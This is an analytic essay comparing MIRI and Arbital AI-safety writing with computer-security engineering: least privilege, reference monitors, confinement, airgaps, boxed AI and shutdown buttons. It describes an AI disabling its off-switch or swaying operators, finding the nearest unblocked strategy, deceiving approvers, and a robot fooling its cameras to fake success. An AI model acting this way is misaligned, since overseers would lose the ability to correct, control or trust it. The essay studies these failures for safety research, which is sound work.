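Arbital's writers derive several other rules from the same idea. "Niceness is the first line of defense" asks designers to plan as though every barrier were missing or had failed. In the omnipotence test, designers consider whether the AI would cause disaster if it suddenly knew everything and could do anything. If it would, only its lack of power is holding it back, and the designers have built the wrong AI. They should imagine that the AI will unexpectedly get Internet access, and design one that would be safe if it did.

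Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* gives names to the ways of avoiding harm:

| | What it means | With Internet access | With a shutdown button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing | The AI wants to do the right thing in an area | It uses the connection to do good | It wants the button to exist and to reflect what the operators decide |
| Limiting | The AI doesn't think or act in areas where its goals may be wrong | It ignores the connection until programmers approve the subject | It never thinks about the button |
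| Opposing | People try to stop an AI that would do harm if it could | They cut the connection and put the processors in a Faraday cage | They pull a big red lever that cuts off the electricity |

The writers prefer directing and limiting, and keep opposing as a fallback. "Limiting" here means restricting what the AI thinks about, not what it can access. An access limit of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder recommended would come under opposing, because that is where Arbital's scheme puts the airgap. But an engineer who follows least privilege isn't necessarily opposing anyone. The engineer denies a solitaire program access to the player's email because a card game doesn't need it, even if nobody suspects the program of being malicious. Arbital's scheme has no separate category for a power that an AI never receives because its task doesn't require it.

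### The argument in five steps

Neither Yudkowsky nor his co-writers lay the argument out formally. Put together from the Arbital entries and the 2017 dialogues, it goes roughly like this:

1. A strong enough search finds holes that its designers missed.
2. If designers rely on access limits to contain an AI that would do harm, safety depends on the AI's search for a way out coming up empty.
3. Deep security removes assumptions of that kind, whereas a stronger barrier leaves them in place.
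4. Only an AI that doesn't search for ways to do harm removes this one.
5. Designers should therefore get the AI's goals right first, and add access limits as a fallback.

The claim about strong searches needs a qualification. As Coral says in the first dialogue, even a brilliant attacker can't make a program misbehave if the program has no way to misbehave. MIRI's writers can defend only the weaker claim that designers will seldom know that no holes remain. Their story of the fortress and the timing attack illustrates this well, because the builder had a valid proof of the wrong thing.

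They have another reason to expect holes when the AI can communicate with people. In the essay on the AI safety mindset, Arbital's writers describe human brains as complicated, poorly understood systems with no security guarantees. They think it extremely likely that a far more intelligent adversary could manipulate anyone it can show information to. They consider security against a superintelligence "unobtainable", and think people who somehow achieved it would find it very hard to know they had.

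Some limits on access depend more than others on a program failing to find a way around them. If a program can reach a secret file and a guard stands in the way, the program's search might find a way past the guard. In Hardy's capability design, by contrast, the compiler has no route to the billing file unless the trusted computing base has a flaw. Safety still depends on a search finding nothing, but only a search for flaws in a small base that the designers can examine. *Containment Verification* (2026) proposes a formally verified boundary that covers every action an AI could send through it, whether or not the AI is aligned, though people must still choose correctly which actions to permit.

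This is the choice MIRI's writers can best defend. The AI in Bur's story harms the patient by answering questions, the one power it was meant to have. Least authority can't take that power away without making the adviser useless. More open-ended tasks require more power, and their outcomes depend more on what the AI is trying to do with it.

### What the hash example supports

In the password ladder, Coral moves from hiding the password file to storing hashes, and this step serves as a model of deep security in the argument about goals. But hashing works because a computer can check whether a user has typed the right password without storing the password itself.

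The change to hashes helps because it removes a power the system did not need, and least authority works the same way. Coral and Hardy both ask what the task requires and remove the rest. Neither tries to change what anyone wants, and after the change to hashes there are still as many thieves, searching just as hard.

Taken alone, then, the example supports strict limits on access at least as well as it supports putting the AI's goals first. The equivalent in AI design would be a system that never receives passwords, network connections or files it doesn't need for its task. Coral's advice to remove assumptions is sound, but a designer could follow it by removing either the search or the things the search might find.

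Hashing also relies on a search failing, because a thief who has the hashes can still test guesses against them. If a password is one of 2^128 equally likely strings (about 3.4 × 10^38), a thief who makes a billion billion guesses a second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all. Cryptographers are content to rely on a search failing when they can estimate how long it would take and many experts have looked for shortcuts. They distrust a search whose size nobody can estimate. Arbital's writers could fairly answer that nobody can estimate the size of an AI's search for ways out, since nobody can list the routes. That is a good reason to distrust an airgap, but it applies less to a small, well-studied boundary.

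The best argument for putting goals first is that AI designers would be creating the adversary themselves and could choose not to. People who store passwords don't have that choice, because thieves already exist and will look for a way in. Arbital acknowledges that this idea didn't come from security engineering. It describes the rule against facing a superhuman adversary in the first place as the one part of its mindset "that doesn't have a strong analogue in traditional computer security".

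### What an AI with good goals still takes for granted

Arbital's own scheme gives two ways to avoid a harmful search, directing the AI and limiting it. Directing requires an AI with the right goals, but limiting requires only that the AI stay out of subjects where its goals might be wrong. So the scheme doesn't support the claim that only good goals will work. It implies that designers should care about what the AI computes before they care about the barriers around it.

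Removing the harmful search also requires a new assumption, that the designers have succeeded in removing it. Coral wanted assumptions to be true as well as few, so it matters which one is more likely to hold. Yudkowsky himself thinks that training produces mismatched goals by default. In 2001 he told designers to assume that a harmful AI would probably succeed in hiding its thoughts. If so, they can't confirm that the search is gone by inspecting those thoughts. An engineer can test whether a network cable is unplugged, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI would misuse the network.

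A comment on the LessWrong post *Useful does not mean secure* argues that designers need very low failure rates in conditions where they don't yet face an adversary. Suppose they have a detector meant to catch a dangerous search before it takes hold. While the detector works, nothing clever is trying to defeat it. If it fails by chance, a clever opponent can emerge and make the failure hard to correct. On this view, getting the goals right is more like building a reliable aircraft than defending a bank. The comment assumes that AI abilities will grow gradually rather than in a sudden leap.

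The conclusion also depends on what "first" means. In Arbital's entries, it mostly refers to what designers should think about first and which defence they should trust. Neither meaning requires building the goals before the barriers or spending less effort on the barriers. A reactor's engineers hope never to need the containment shell, but they have to assume that the core has melted when they decide how thick to make the shell. By the same reasoning, whoever designs the airgap should assume that the AI is hostile, while the AI's designers should work as if there were no airgap. Arbital's entries state the advice for the AI's designers explicitly but leave readers to infer the advice for the airgap's designers.

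### The objection about cost

The Arbital commenter who wanted to find workable approaches first and make them secure later also had a more general complaint about MIRI's advice, though they described their disagreement as fairly mild. They wrote that recommending the security mindset often implies that the damage from attacks would outweigh the extra work of preventing them. A company can weigh one against the other in ordinary security, but the commenter argued that the choice in AI is between two ways of failing.

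Some proposals for controlling AI would fail for practical reasons, because they cost too much or work only if AI develops in an unlikely way. Others look troubling to somebody with a security mindset. Researchers who work on one kind of problem have less time for the other, so MIRI would have to show either that the second kind is certain to be fatal unless researchers deal with it now, or that it is more likely than the first or easier to fix. The commenter thought nobody had yet shown this, and that attempts to do so relied mostly on claims about sudden AI progress, which the commenter found "pretty implausible".

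Yudkowsky's best reply draws on the conservative assumptions of 2001. If a mistake can't be undone and might affect everyone, even a small chance of it justifies a great deal of work. If an AI's abilities might increase sharply within weeks, there will be no time to make a workable approach secure, and Coral's warning about adding robustness afterwards applies. But the reply depends on progress being that fast, and if it were gradual over years, researchers could follow the commenter's order of work.

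The objection also applies to the order of goals and limits, which the commenter did not discuss. Engineers can withhold a password or a network connection now. Nobody knows how long it will take to learn how to give an AI the right goals, or whether the first method that works will be affordable. Someone could fully agree with MIRI's writers about which defence to trust and still decide to spend the next month on access limits. Arbital's entries rank the defences by how much a designer should rely on them. To decide where to spend effort, a designer would also need to know what each defence costs and how much risk it removes.

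### The shutdown button

Arbital's writers raise a more serious difficulty themselves. They call implementing the non-adversarial principle "a major open problem" and illustrate it with a button that suspends the AI to disk. Under the principle, the AI must want the button to exist and want to be suspended when somebody presses it. It must also want the button to reflect the operators' decision, without trying to influence that decision, and want nothing to follow except an orderly shutdown.

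An AI whose only aim is to fetch coffee would plan to stay switched on, even with no instinct for survival, because it can't fetch the coffee if somebody has switched it off. This is an example of what researchers call instrumental convergence, in which very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps.

Some invented numbers show why the obvious repairs fail. Suppose the AI gives a value of 10 to fetching the coffee and a value *s* to an orderly shutdown, and expects the operators to press the button with probability *p*. The value it expects is then

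(1 − *p*) × 10 + *p* × *s*.

If *s* is 0, the AI gains 0.1 for each percentage point by which it lowers *p*, the chance of a press, so it has a reason to disable the button or talk the operators out of pressing it. If the programmers raise *s* to 12, the AI gains by getting the operators to press the button. The AI has no reason to influence them only when *s* is exactly 10, because *p* then drops out of the sum.

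An AI that doesn't care whether anyone presses its off-switch has no reason to preserve the switch. Yudkowsky points out that an AI that rewrites its own code or builds other AIs will tend to leave out any safety code it is indifferent to. So the AI needs to want to keep the switch. But this desire can also go wrong, because the AI might repair the switch when it breaks, or substitute its own idea of what an off-switch should do and shut down "extra hard".

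Arbital describes similar repairs in words. If programmers add a clause that makes the AI want to have a shutdown button, it will want the button to stay unpressed. If they make it want whatever the operators want, it has a reason to change what the operators want. If they make it want to shut down after a press, it may first build a second AI to fetch the coffee. Each repair blocks one plan, and the search moves on to the next best plan still open, which Arbital calls the "nearest unblocked strategy". These repairs are the kind of patches Coral warned against.

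Limiting what an AI thinks about runs into trouble too. An AI that never thought about the button would have no plans for it, but the button is part of the world, and an AI that looks for the best explanation of what it observes will tend to discover it. The writers don't know how to divide the world into subjects to prevent this. In general, they say, the searches people want to run contain smaller searches they don't want. Yudkowsky was more hopeful in 2001, when he expected a Friendly AI to see the need for safeguards and help build them.

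None of this refutes the principle. A designer can know what a safe AI would have to be like without knowing how to make one, and an unsolved problem about goals doesn't make an airgap stronger. Many safeguards take effect only after something else has gone wrong, so Yudkowsky also suggests the more modest target of an AI that leaves its safeguards alone and has no incentive to interfere with them.

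MIRI's writers treat access limits as a fallback, but by their own account nobody knows how to build the first line of defence, an AI with the right goals. Their answer is to wait, which is consistent with that admission. In their view, a security expert asked for an operating system that will stay unhackable for a century, with the fate of the world at stake, should reply, "Please don't have the fate of the world depend on that." But people who build a very capable AI before anyone has solved the problem of its goals will be relying on whatever limits they have put around it, and those limits will have to be much stronger than a fallback that nobody expects to need.

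## Did their writing contain no lesson for system design?

MIRI's writers took more than an attitude from computer security; they also gave advice about how to build systems. But most of that advice is about restricting what an AI wants or thinks about. They wrote much less about dividing a system into parts and deciding what each part may access.

### Waiting for a yes

Yudkowsky's clearest design advice is an aside in MIRI's first dialogue of 2017. He recounts a discussion about measuring a growing AI's rate of improvement, in case a breakthrough happened overnight with nobody watching. The other person doubted that an AGI would gain power that fast. Yudkowsky answered that designers should measure how much the system has improved and, once it passes a set amount, suspend it until a programmer has checked its progress. That way, they wouldn't have to guess how fast it would gain power.

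Suppose the system improves by *r* units a minute and an operator takes *t* minutes to notice and press a button. The system gains *r* × *t* units before it stops. With a ten-minute delay, it gains one unit at a rate of 0.1 and 10,000 units at a rate of 1,000. A system that suspends at *X* units gains about *X* in both cases, so nobody needs to know *r*. The designers still need a working measure of improvement and a suspension that takes effect. Yudkowsky grants that some other mistake could defeat the design, but he prefers that problem to a system that does harm even when it works as intended.

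He gives similar advice about new abilities. If the AI discovers one, it should wait for an operator to approve its use. This is whitelisting, which forbids everything that nobody has expressly allowed, and it is the same idea as Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. If no operator responds, the ability goes unused. Under a blacklist, the AI could use the ability unless an operator forbade it in time.

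Yudkowsky doesn't specify what would enforce the whitelist. If the AI's own code enforces it, the list protects people only as long as the AI complies. The airgap that MIRI's writers keep as a fallback doesn't have this weakness, because a physical disconnection from the network works whether or not the AI cooperates.

### An AI that paints cars pink

The most developed proposal for a limited system is in Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*. A task-directed AGI follows orders from people and can finish each one with limited effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such an AI a genie, in contrast to a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own. A genie can ask its users what they mean, and its designers can in principle limit its power to what its orders require. *Task-directed AGI* suggests that this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", but warns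 that users will be tempted to misuse a genie for as long as they have it.

Yudkowsky nevertheless advised people to think about sovereigns first. He expected this to produce a more complete list of problems, which designers could then check against any proposed genie. This may partly explain why MIRI wrote so much about goals even though its researchers had more modest systems in mind. In a footnote to the strategy document *2018 Update*, MIRI's executive director, Soares (2018), explains that the basic alignment problems his colleagues hoped to tackle were those of an AGI doing limited tasks.

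Yudkowsky's 2016 Arbital page *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* uses the example of an AI asked to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The AI should do only that. It shouldn't run people over, use poisonous paint because it is cheaper, or build tiny machines that keep copying themselves after they have painted the last car. It shouldn't want more resources than the job takes, and it should ask its users before it develops new technology or takes over new resources.

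This comes close to the Principle of Least Authority. Yudkowsky also wants an abort button that switches off both the AI and any machines it has built. In Miller's terms, he is concerned with authority rather than permission, because those machines could carry on the AI's work after it had lost every access right. But he describes the limit on resources mainly in terms of the goals the AI should have, whereas least authority restricts a program regardless of its goals.

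In a long exchange under Arbital's entry on task-directed AGI, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that asking for approval would quickly become impractical because a genie needs people for every medium- or long-term decision. People might need AI help to make those decisions, and the AIs helping them would need people too. He suggested a system that asks a person only occasionally and otherwise acts on a prediction of the answer.

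Yudkowsky doubted that anyone had shown how to make such a system safe. He worried that it would search for proposals people would approve and find one that would kill them but that they would approve by mistake. This is a good objection to Christiano's system, but it also applies when a real operator says yes. Approval protects people only if the operator understands the proposal and the AI isn't selecting proposals for how good they look to the operator.

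A commenter under Arbital's list of open problems described a small case of this. Researchers had trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot, and then to bring about whatever it recognised as success. The robot put the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it were inside. As the commenter remembered it, the researchers solved the problem by also giving the robot the positions of its joints. This added a second kind of measurement that didn't share the cameras' blind spot.

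### Thinking as little as possible

Yudkowsky had a principle that sounds like least privilege. Arbital's *Minimality principle*, which he last edited in October 2017, also calls it the "Principle of Least Everything". It starts from the idea that every bit of extra power makes the first AGI more dangerous. The AGI's builders should therefore use it for the least dangerous plan that would stop later AGIs from destroying the world. By this he means the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, not the one with the fewest risky physical actions.

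The same rule applies inside the AI. If it is dangerous for the AI to search every field at once for ways to achieve a goal, its designers might keep routine searches within one field and make wider searches rare and visible to programmers. The AI would need permission for each wider search, and operators would check the results before it continued.

The car painter example helps separate this restriction from others. Its designers could restrict what it wants, so that it wants to paint only cars. They could restrict what it thinks about, so that it makes plans about paint and never about human psychology. Or they could restrict what it can affect, by connecting it only to a paint sprayer. The first restriction could fail because the designers specified the wrong goal, the second because the AI worked out something it wasn't supposed to think about, and the third because it found a way past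 the sprayer's controls.

Corrigibility, another of MIRI's design goals, mostly concerns what an AI wants. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues devoted a paper to it, *Corrigibility* (2015). According to the Alignment Forum definition reproduced by Longterm Wiki, a corrigible agent doesn't interfere when people try to correct it or fix their own mistakes in building it. It lets them shut it down or reprogram it even if this would stop it achieving its goals. None of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles covers this, and they had little need for one that did, because an administrator can normally replace a faulty program without its cooperation.

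So MIRI did have a rule of least cognition, and Yudkowsky explicitly ranked it above counting physical risks. The rule only partly replaced least authority, since Arbital's *Limited AGI* argues that an AI with limited tasks may need only limited "material and cognitive powers". But MIRI's writers worked out the limits on cognition in more detail than the limits on material powers, with proposals for keeping searches narrow and for stopping once a solution is good enough.

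MIRI's writers had a reason to care about cognition, since access limits alone wouldn't have made the adviser in Viliam Bur's story both safe and useful. Arbital proposes a "behaviorist genie", an AI that is allowed to understand materials and machines very well but models human minds only in very limited ways. Such an AI would probably never have found the answer that led to the suicide.

As with the shutdown button, nobody knows how to keep an AI from thinking about a subject. Arbital's writers explain that part of the difficulty is that an AGI has no separate handmade modules for thinking about cars and planes, so designers can't simply set the two abilities at different levels. Both may come from the same general machinery.

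This is a good reason to doubt that least privilege can work neatly inside such a mind, but a much weaker reason to neglect the programs and devices around it. Designers could give one copy of the AI the paint sprayer and another the account for ordering paint, even if both copies can think about anything, because that division depends only on which connections each copy has.

### Safeguards for the whole system

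MIRI discussed engineering more directly in a 2014 essay on groundwork for AGI safety engineering, which drew on its interviews with security architects. The essay divides research into verification, which looks for ways to be confident that a complex system matches its specification, and requirements research, which tries to work out what the specification should be.

Many security engineers would recognise the proposals for verification. They include tools for inspecting AI systems, libraries of verified software, and "clean-slate" hardware and software projects such as HACMS and SAFE, which aim for high assurance at every stage. Under requirements, the essay lists checks on an AI's behaviour that can restrict what the system affects, whatever its goals. Designers could restrict its output channel, install tripwires, or use a simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller takes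 over when a complicated one leaves safe limits.

The essay also treats some parts of an AI as more critical than others. If an AI rewrites its own software, its designers might accept occasional mistakes in how it recognises objects or produces speech. They would want much stronger assurance about its core decision-making, including the module that approves changes to the AI. This core resembles a trusted computing base. The essay doesn't discuss how to keep a faulty speech module from interfering with the core. If the speech module can write to the core's memory, its errors can corrupt the core and, through it, the rest of the system.

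MIRI added that checks on an AGI are unusually difficult because the AGI has to help regulate itself, or it may use its abilities to look for loopholes. Yudkowsky had argued similarly for the AI's consent in 2001. But the essay describes verification and requirements research as complementary, and it says MIRI worked mostly on requirements partly because fewer people did. So in 2014 MIRI left much of the engineering to others without rejecting it.

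Arbital's *Boxed AI* discusses the extreme case of limiting access, an AI with almost no way to affect the outside world. It suggests that people might safely learn from such an AI whether certain theorems, chosen in advance, have proofs. If a separate program checks each proof and reports only that it is valid, the AI can't write anything to the people outside and can influence them only through whether the program reports success for each theorem. But nobody knows how to save the world with that information. *Boxed AI* says the main difficulty is finding a channel that is useful enough to matter but can't be used to manipulate the operators.

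This argument is about authority, since it counts what the AI could do through the people who read its output. It shows that an ambitious task may require a lot of authority even if the AI is given no more than it needs. But a project meant to change the course of history is an unusually demanding test of limits on authority, and they may still be useful for smaller tasks.

### The eight principles compared

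The table compares Saltzer and Schroeder's principles with these texts. "Stated" means MIRI's writers give a general rule. "Partly stated" means they give only an example or cover only part of the principle.

| Principle | In MIRI's writing | Nearest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Stated | In MIRI's dialogue, Coral wants "a simple, solid story" about why a system is secure, and accepts extra defences only if the system stays easy to understand. |
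| Fail-safe defaults | Stated | Yudkowsky wants an AI to use only the methods that its operator has approved. |
| Complete mediation | Partly stated | Arbital's minimality entry requires permission for every search across all fields, but has no rule for every access to a file or device. |
| Open design | Partly stated | Coral expects any competent programmer to ask skilled people to attack a new idea, but doesn't require a public design. |
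| Separation of privilege | Partly stated | Coral suggests sending a confirmation text to a user's phone in case somebody has read the password over the user's shoulder. |
| Least privilege | Partly stated | Arbital's writers would limit a task-directed AGI's power to what its tasks require, but give no such rule for its separate components. |
| Least common mechanism | Absent | Coral warns that one way of reading the disk may expose all seven keys, but doesn't advise designers to share less machinery. |
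| Psychological acceptability | Partly stated | Coral wants users to be able to see a password as they type it, because hiding it discourages long passwords. |

MIRI's writers are weakest on least privilege, separation of privilege and least common mechanism, the principles that limit the damage a flaw can do.

Separation of privilege is more complicated than the table can show, because MIRI's writers illustrate the principle but don't apply it to approving an AI's actions. Coral's confirmation text is an example, since a thief who had only the password would fail. Amber remarks that a door with two locks may be safer than a door with one, and Coral's seven-key argument explains why the conditions have to be independent. But in the minimality entry, operators give permission for a dangerous search and later check its results. If the same people do both, an AI that can mislead them at the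 first step may also be able to mislead them at the second.

Complete mediation is similar. Requiring a "yes" before every new technology, new resource or wide search would stop the AI at many important points, but it would leave routine access unchecked. An AI could still do harm with a tool its operators approved long ago, as the Tymshare compiler did with the license Tymshare's staff had given it.

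Yudkowsky came closer to dividing an AI into parts in a piece of online fiction from the 2020s. The post *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces his list of rules for building a limited AI in a hurry. Where possible, designers in the story would use a separate copy of the AI for each stage of a job, and no copy would look beyond the end of its own stage. Another part would check whether a plan had long-range effects. It would answer only yes or no, and the planner couldn't use the answers to improve its plans. The AI would also learn only what it needed for its task.

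These rules do give different parts different powers, and the yes-or-no answer is a deliberately narrow connection between them. But the rules mostly limit what each part can know and foresee, and they don't specify which files, tools or networks each part could reach. The list also appeared after MIRI had developed its argument from computer security, so it isn't evidence that the idea was originally part of that argument.

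### What their silence can prove

Ignorance of capability security probably doesn't explain the gap. In December 2009, a user of LessWrong, which Yudkowsky had helped found earlier that year, asked a commenter who specialised in cryptography about the object-capability model and eliminating ambient authority. The cryptographer remembered reading about the model and about E, Mark Miller's programming language, and thinking it sounded like a good idea. Other commenters knew that Miller was working on a related project at Google. They attributed the slow adoption of capabilities to inertia and to the extra understanding required of users.

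The cryptographer considered it a low priority for the time being, because no security measure seemed likely to make a bad outcome from advanced AI much less probable without a huge cost. The cryptographer thought that, with more resources, somebody should work out the actual costs and benefits. The discussion was about making society's networks safer rather than how to organise an AI project. Another commenter imagined a computer that would maintain itself under capability rules, but worried that a good one might be dangerously close to an AI that rewrites itself. The exchange shows that people near MIRI knew the idea, but not that Yudkowsky read the thread or shared the cryptographer's view.

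A single passage is enough to refute the claim that MIRI's writers drew no design lesson at all, and the advice on whitelisting does so. It is harder to establish the narrower claim that they had no rule of least authority for separate components. How much their silence proves depends on how likely they were to publish such a rule if they had one. Call that probability *d*, and suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that they had the rule or didn't. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that they had it is

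(1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*).

If *d* is 90%, this comes to about 9%. If *d* is only 20%, it is about 44%, and the search has hardly changed the estimate.

For most of the period, *d* was probably high. MIRI's writers published at length about how to limit an AI, including early ideas they admitted they couldn't yet implement, so a rule for components would have fitted in easily. That changed in November 2018, when Soares announced that most of MIRI's new results would stay inside the institute unless somebody explicitly decided to release them. The predecessor of the new research had begun about three years earlier, so the unpublished work overlaps in time with the Arbital entries on limited AI.

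Soares gave several reasons for the policy. Research that made alignment less confusing might also help other people build more powerful AI, and it was hard to tell in advance which ideas would do so. Researchers had also reported that they thought more freely in private. He expected substantial drawbacks, including less scientific feedback from outsiders. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told Axios (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018) that the policy would at least produce evidence about the effects of such policies.

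This secrecy is consistent with open design, because MIRI wasn't hiding how a system worked in order to protect it. But the secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to know what MIRI's researchers thought about architecture. Soares disclosed a few themes of their work. The researchers wanted a new basis for optimization that would be easier to inspect and align than gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks by many small adjustments. In his appeal to recruits, Soares also mentioned the problem of finding a "loophole-free way to upper-bound the amount of optimization" inside an optimizer, which is a technical version of least cognition. This suggests that the unpublished work also focused more on limiting how an AI thinks than on limiting what its parts can access, though Soares withheld the details that would settle the question.

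## What did security engineers conclude from the failure of patching?

Security engineers relied on patches for years before they turned to architecture. In the 1960s, computers began to serve many users at once, and the US military wanted to keep secrets on these machines from some of their users. The usual method was "penetrate and patch", in which a team of experts attacked the system, its developers closed the holes the team had found, and the team attacked again.

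Roger Schell, a retired Air Force colonel, helped create the Orange Book, the US government's criteria for judging the security of computer systems. In June 2014 he told Muehlhauser, in *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research*, that penetrate and patch failed in the late 1960s and that the failure helped prompt an official study.

The odds under this method favour the attacker. Suppose the experts have fixed 90% of a system's holes, and an attacker independently finds ten of the original holes. The chance that the experts fixed all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the attacker gets in about 65% of the time. If the experts fixed 99%, the attacker still gets in about 10% of the time. In practice both sides tend to find the easiest holes first, which helps the defenders. But the experts can't tell whether they have fixed 90% or 99%, because nobody knows how many holes there were.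 Their repairs can also open new holes, as Tymshare's changes to its file rules did.

### A small part that checks every request

*Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), edited by Ware, presents the findings of a task force that the Defense Department's research agency set up in October 1967 to recommend safeguards for classified information on shared computers. According to Schell, the task force identified the problem clearly and saw how difficult it was, but did not solve it.

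In 1972 a panel under James Anderson, working for the Air Force, proposed a solution called the reference monitor. This is a part of the system that stands between programs and everything they might use. Whenever a program asks to read a file or use a device, the monitor compares the request with the rules and refuses it if they don't allow it. The panel set three requirements:

- The monitor checks every request, and programs have no way around it.
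- Programs can't tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Penetrate and patch was weak because experts can't hope to find every hole in a large system. They might manage it in a small one, so the engineers required the monitor to be small. Programs outside the monitor can then be as faulty as software usually is, because they still have to go through the monitor to reach each file. The engineers had stopped trying to make every program trustworthy and were instead trying to limit how many had to be.

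However, a reference monitor only enforces the rules it is given. Tymshare's operating system checked the compiler's request for the billing file, and a perfect monitor would also have approved it, because the license the staff had given the compiler allowed it. Designers also have to limit each program's authority, a requirement Saltzer and Schroeder added three years later as the principle of least privilege.

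In *An Interview with Peter G. Neumann* (Farrow, 2017), Neumann discusses Multics, a shared computer system that he helped to design from 1965. Its hardware arranged software in rings, so that nothing in an outer ring could damage an inner one. In the early 1970s Saltzer, Schroeder and a colleague did most of the work of adding military-style security levels to Multics, with help from Schell and others. Neumann remembers that this took only "a little jiggling" of the two innermost rings. People often cite Multics as a system designed with security in mind from the start, but engineers also added protection later, and the existing divisions probably made that much easier.

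### Keeping a program from passing on what it knows

A monitor can decide whether a program may read a file, but the program may then pass the contents to somebody else. Butler Lampson named this the confinement problem in 1973. Suppose a firm calculates its wages with a program that an outside supplier wrote. The program needs to read the salaries, so the monitor has to allow that. The firm also wants to be sure that the program won't leave a copy where the supplier can find it. It can forbid the program to keep files or send messages, and it must put the same limits on any other program that this one calls. (Covert channels such as timing would remain.)

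Schell thinks military engineers recognised the problem years before Lampson's paper. They called a machine "multilevel" if it held very sensitive data and had users without clearance to see it. He considers protecting the data on such a machine essentially the same problem, and thinks Lampson contributed the name and part of a taxonomy.

Later researchers worked out an exact version of what the firm wants, called non-interference. Take any public input *p* and any two possible secrets *s* and *t*. The system is safe if an outsider sees the same thing in both cases:

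output(*p*, *s*) = output(*p*, *t*).

If changing the secret never changes what the outsider sees, the outsider can't learn anything about the secret. A program that sends out a password backwards, or only every second letter of it, fails this test, as does one that sends the whole password. Neumann recalls that early work on the idea grew out of a project on a "provably secure" operating system that he worked on for the National Security Agency from 1973 to 1980.

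### What the engineers told MIRI

MIRI's staff heard much of this directly. In 2013 and 2014, Muehlhauser interviewed several people who built or funded highly secure systems and published the conversations on the institute's blog.

One was Greg Morrisett, a Harvard computer scientist who worked on SAFE, a project to redesign hardware, operating system and programming language together. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded it. Morrisett told Muehlhauser that SAFE's hardware treats "pointers as capabilities". A pointer is a value that gives an object's location in the computer's memory. On most machines it is just a number, so a program can make one up and access objects it was never meant to use. SAFE's hardware keeps pointers and numbers apart, and halts a program that tries to use a number as a pointer or to read past the end of an object. A program can therefore access only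 the objects it has been given pointers to. The same rule protected the billing file in Hardy's version of the compiler.

SAFE also attaches a label to every piece of data. If a program adds a secret number to a public one, the hardware and system software label the result secret. The designers aimed for non-interference.

Muehlhauser asked how far engineers can "bolt security onto" an existing system. Morrisett replied that redesigning the system almost always gives better security, and compared two programs for delivering email. Sendmail, the older one, had a long history of security holes. Qmail divides the work among several small programs that run under separate accounts. Morrisett knew of only one bug in qmail that might threaten security, but had lost count of those in sendmail. The comparison suggests that qmail's architecture made it more secure, but not conclusively, since its author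 set out to write a secure program and might have made fewer mistakes under any design.

Morrisett had also seen a security requirement improve a design. He and his colleagues wanted to prove that a checking program for Google's Native Client was correct, but the proof was too hard for their tools. They invented a simpler method of checking that was easier to prove correct and also ran faster. This case shows that a secure design needn't run slower, though it doesn't refute Coral's claim in MIRI's second dialogue that robust software takes longer to develop.

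Kathleen Fisher, who managed a related programme at DARPA, addressed AI more directly. When Muehlhauser quoted an engineer who couldn't see how anyone would apply formal proofs to a system that keeps changing as it learns, she suggested the simplex architecture, in which a simple backup controller can take over from the intelligent system. Engineers then have to verify the backup, the monitor that decides when to use it, and the switch between the two systems, but not the intelligent system itself. She thought existing methods could handle these smaller parts.

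This is the 1972 idea with an autopilot in place of an ordinary program. It works if somebody can specify the safe limits. Engineers can do that for an aircraft's speed and angle, but nobody could have specified limits that let Viliam Bur's adviser answer medical questions but ruled out the fatal answer. For such a task, the monitor would need to understand nearly as much as the system it watches.

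### Why a proof scores only eight

In May 2014, Muehlhauser interviewed Benjamin Pierce, another member of the SAFE team, in *Benjamin Pierce on clean-slate security architectures*. The team had hoped to verify SAFE's operating system, but the code was too large and changed too fast. Instead, they proved properties of simplified models of the main mechanisms and tested larger pieces with random inputs. Muehlhauser asked Pierce for betting odds on how secure this made the system.

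Pierce gave a rough score of 1 to an ordinary system that engineers had built well and tested in use, and 8 to one with a fully verified operating system. He thought a finished SAFE, with its partial proofs, might get a 4. These are gut estimates with no unit, so a score of 8 doesn't mean break-ins are eight times rarer.

Every proof rests on assumptions, so he reserved scores above 8 for designs that give some assurance that damage will stay limited even if an assumption is false. A proof about software, for example, assumes that the hardware works correctly, but an attacker with access to the processor might make it malfunction by heating it with a hair dryer.

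SAFE's designers therefore wanted as little "omniprivileged" code as possible. Pierce used the word for code that could make the machine do anything if an attacker got it to misbehave, including the code that checks the security policy and the code that recycles unused memory. The designers hoped to write the rest of the operating system as compartments with limited rights, which the hardware would keep apart. Pierce added that they had not yet shown this could work.

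This answer goes further than Coral's advice that designers make as few assumptions as they can and be sure those are true. Pierce agrees, but also asks how much the designers lose if an assumption is false anyway.

| Interviewee | Point about architecture | What Muehlhauser asked next |
|---|---|---|
| Morrisett | qmail's design made it easier to get most things right. | Nothing, because the interview ended there. |
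| Fisher | Engineers can verify a small monitor instead of the intelligent system. | Whether safe systems need more research that has to happen in sequence. |
| Pierce | A small core and compartments limit the damage when assumptions fail. | Whether formal verification really adds much security. |
| Schell | The Anderson panel defined the reference monitor. | Who else had worked on a problem a decade or two ahead. |

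Muehlhauser's questions were sensible for the head of a small institute that had to decide what to work on. He wanted to know how early research must start, how much a proof is worth, and whether engineers can add safety at the end. He brought up Lampson's confinement problem himself, but as an example of people starting early, even though keeping an AI in a box is the same kind of problem. He didn't ask Pierce what the compartments of an AI system might be, or Fisher what a monitor for a very capable AI would have to check.

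MIRI's 2014 essay on safety engineering draws on these conversations and includes the simplex architecture and the clean-slate projects among its proposals. But it leaves out Pierce's reason for compartments, which was that designers should plan for the possibility that their own proof rests on a mistake.

### The argument over Qubes

Three years later, the same gap came up when readers argued over Coral's rule in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. The rule is that robustness has to extend from a system's exposed parts to everything connected with them.

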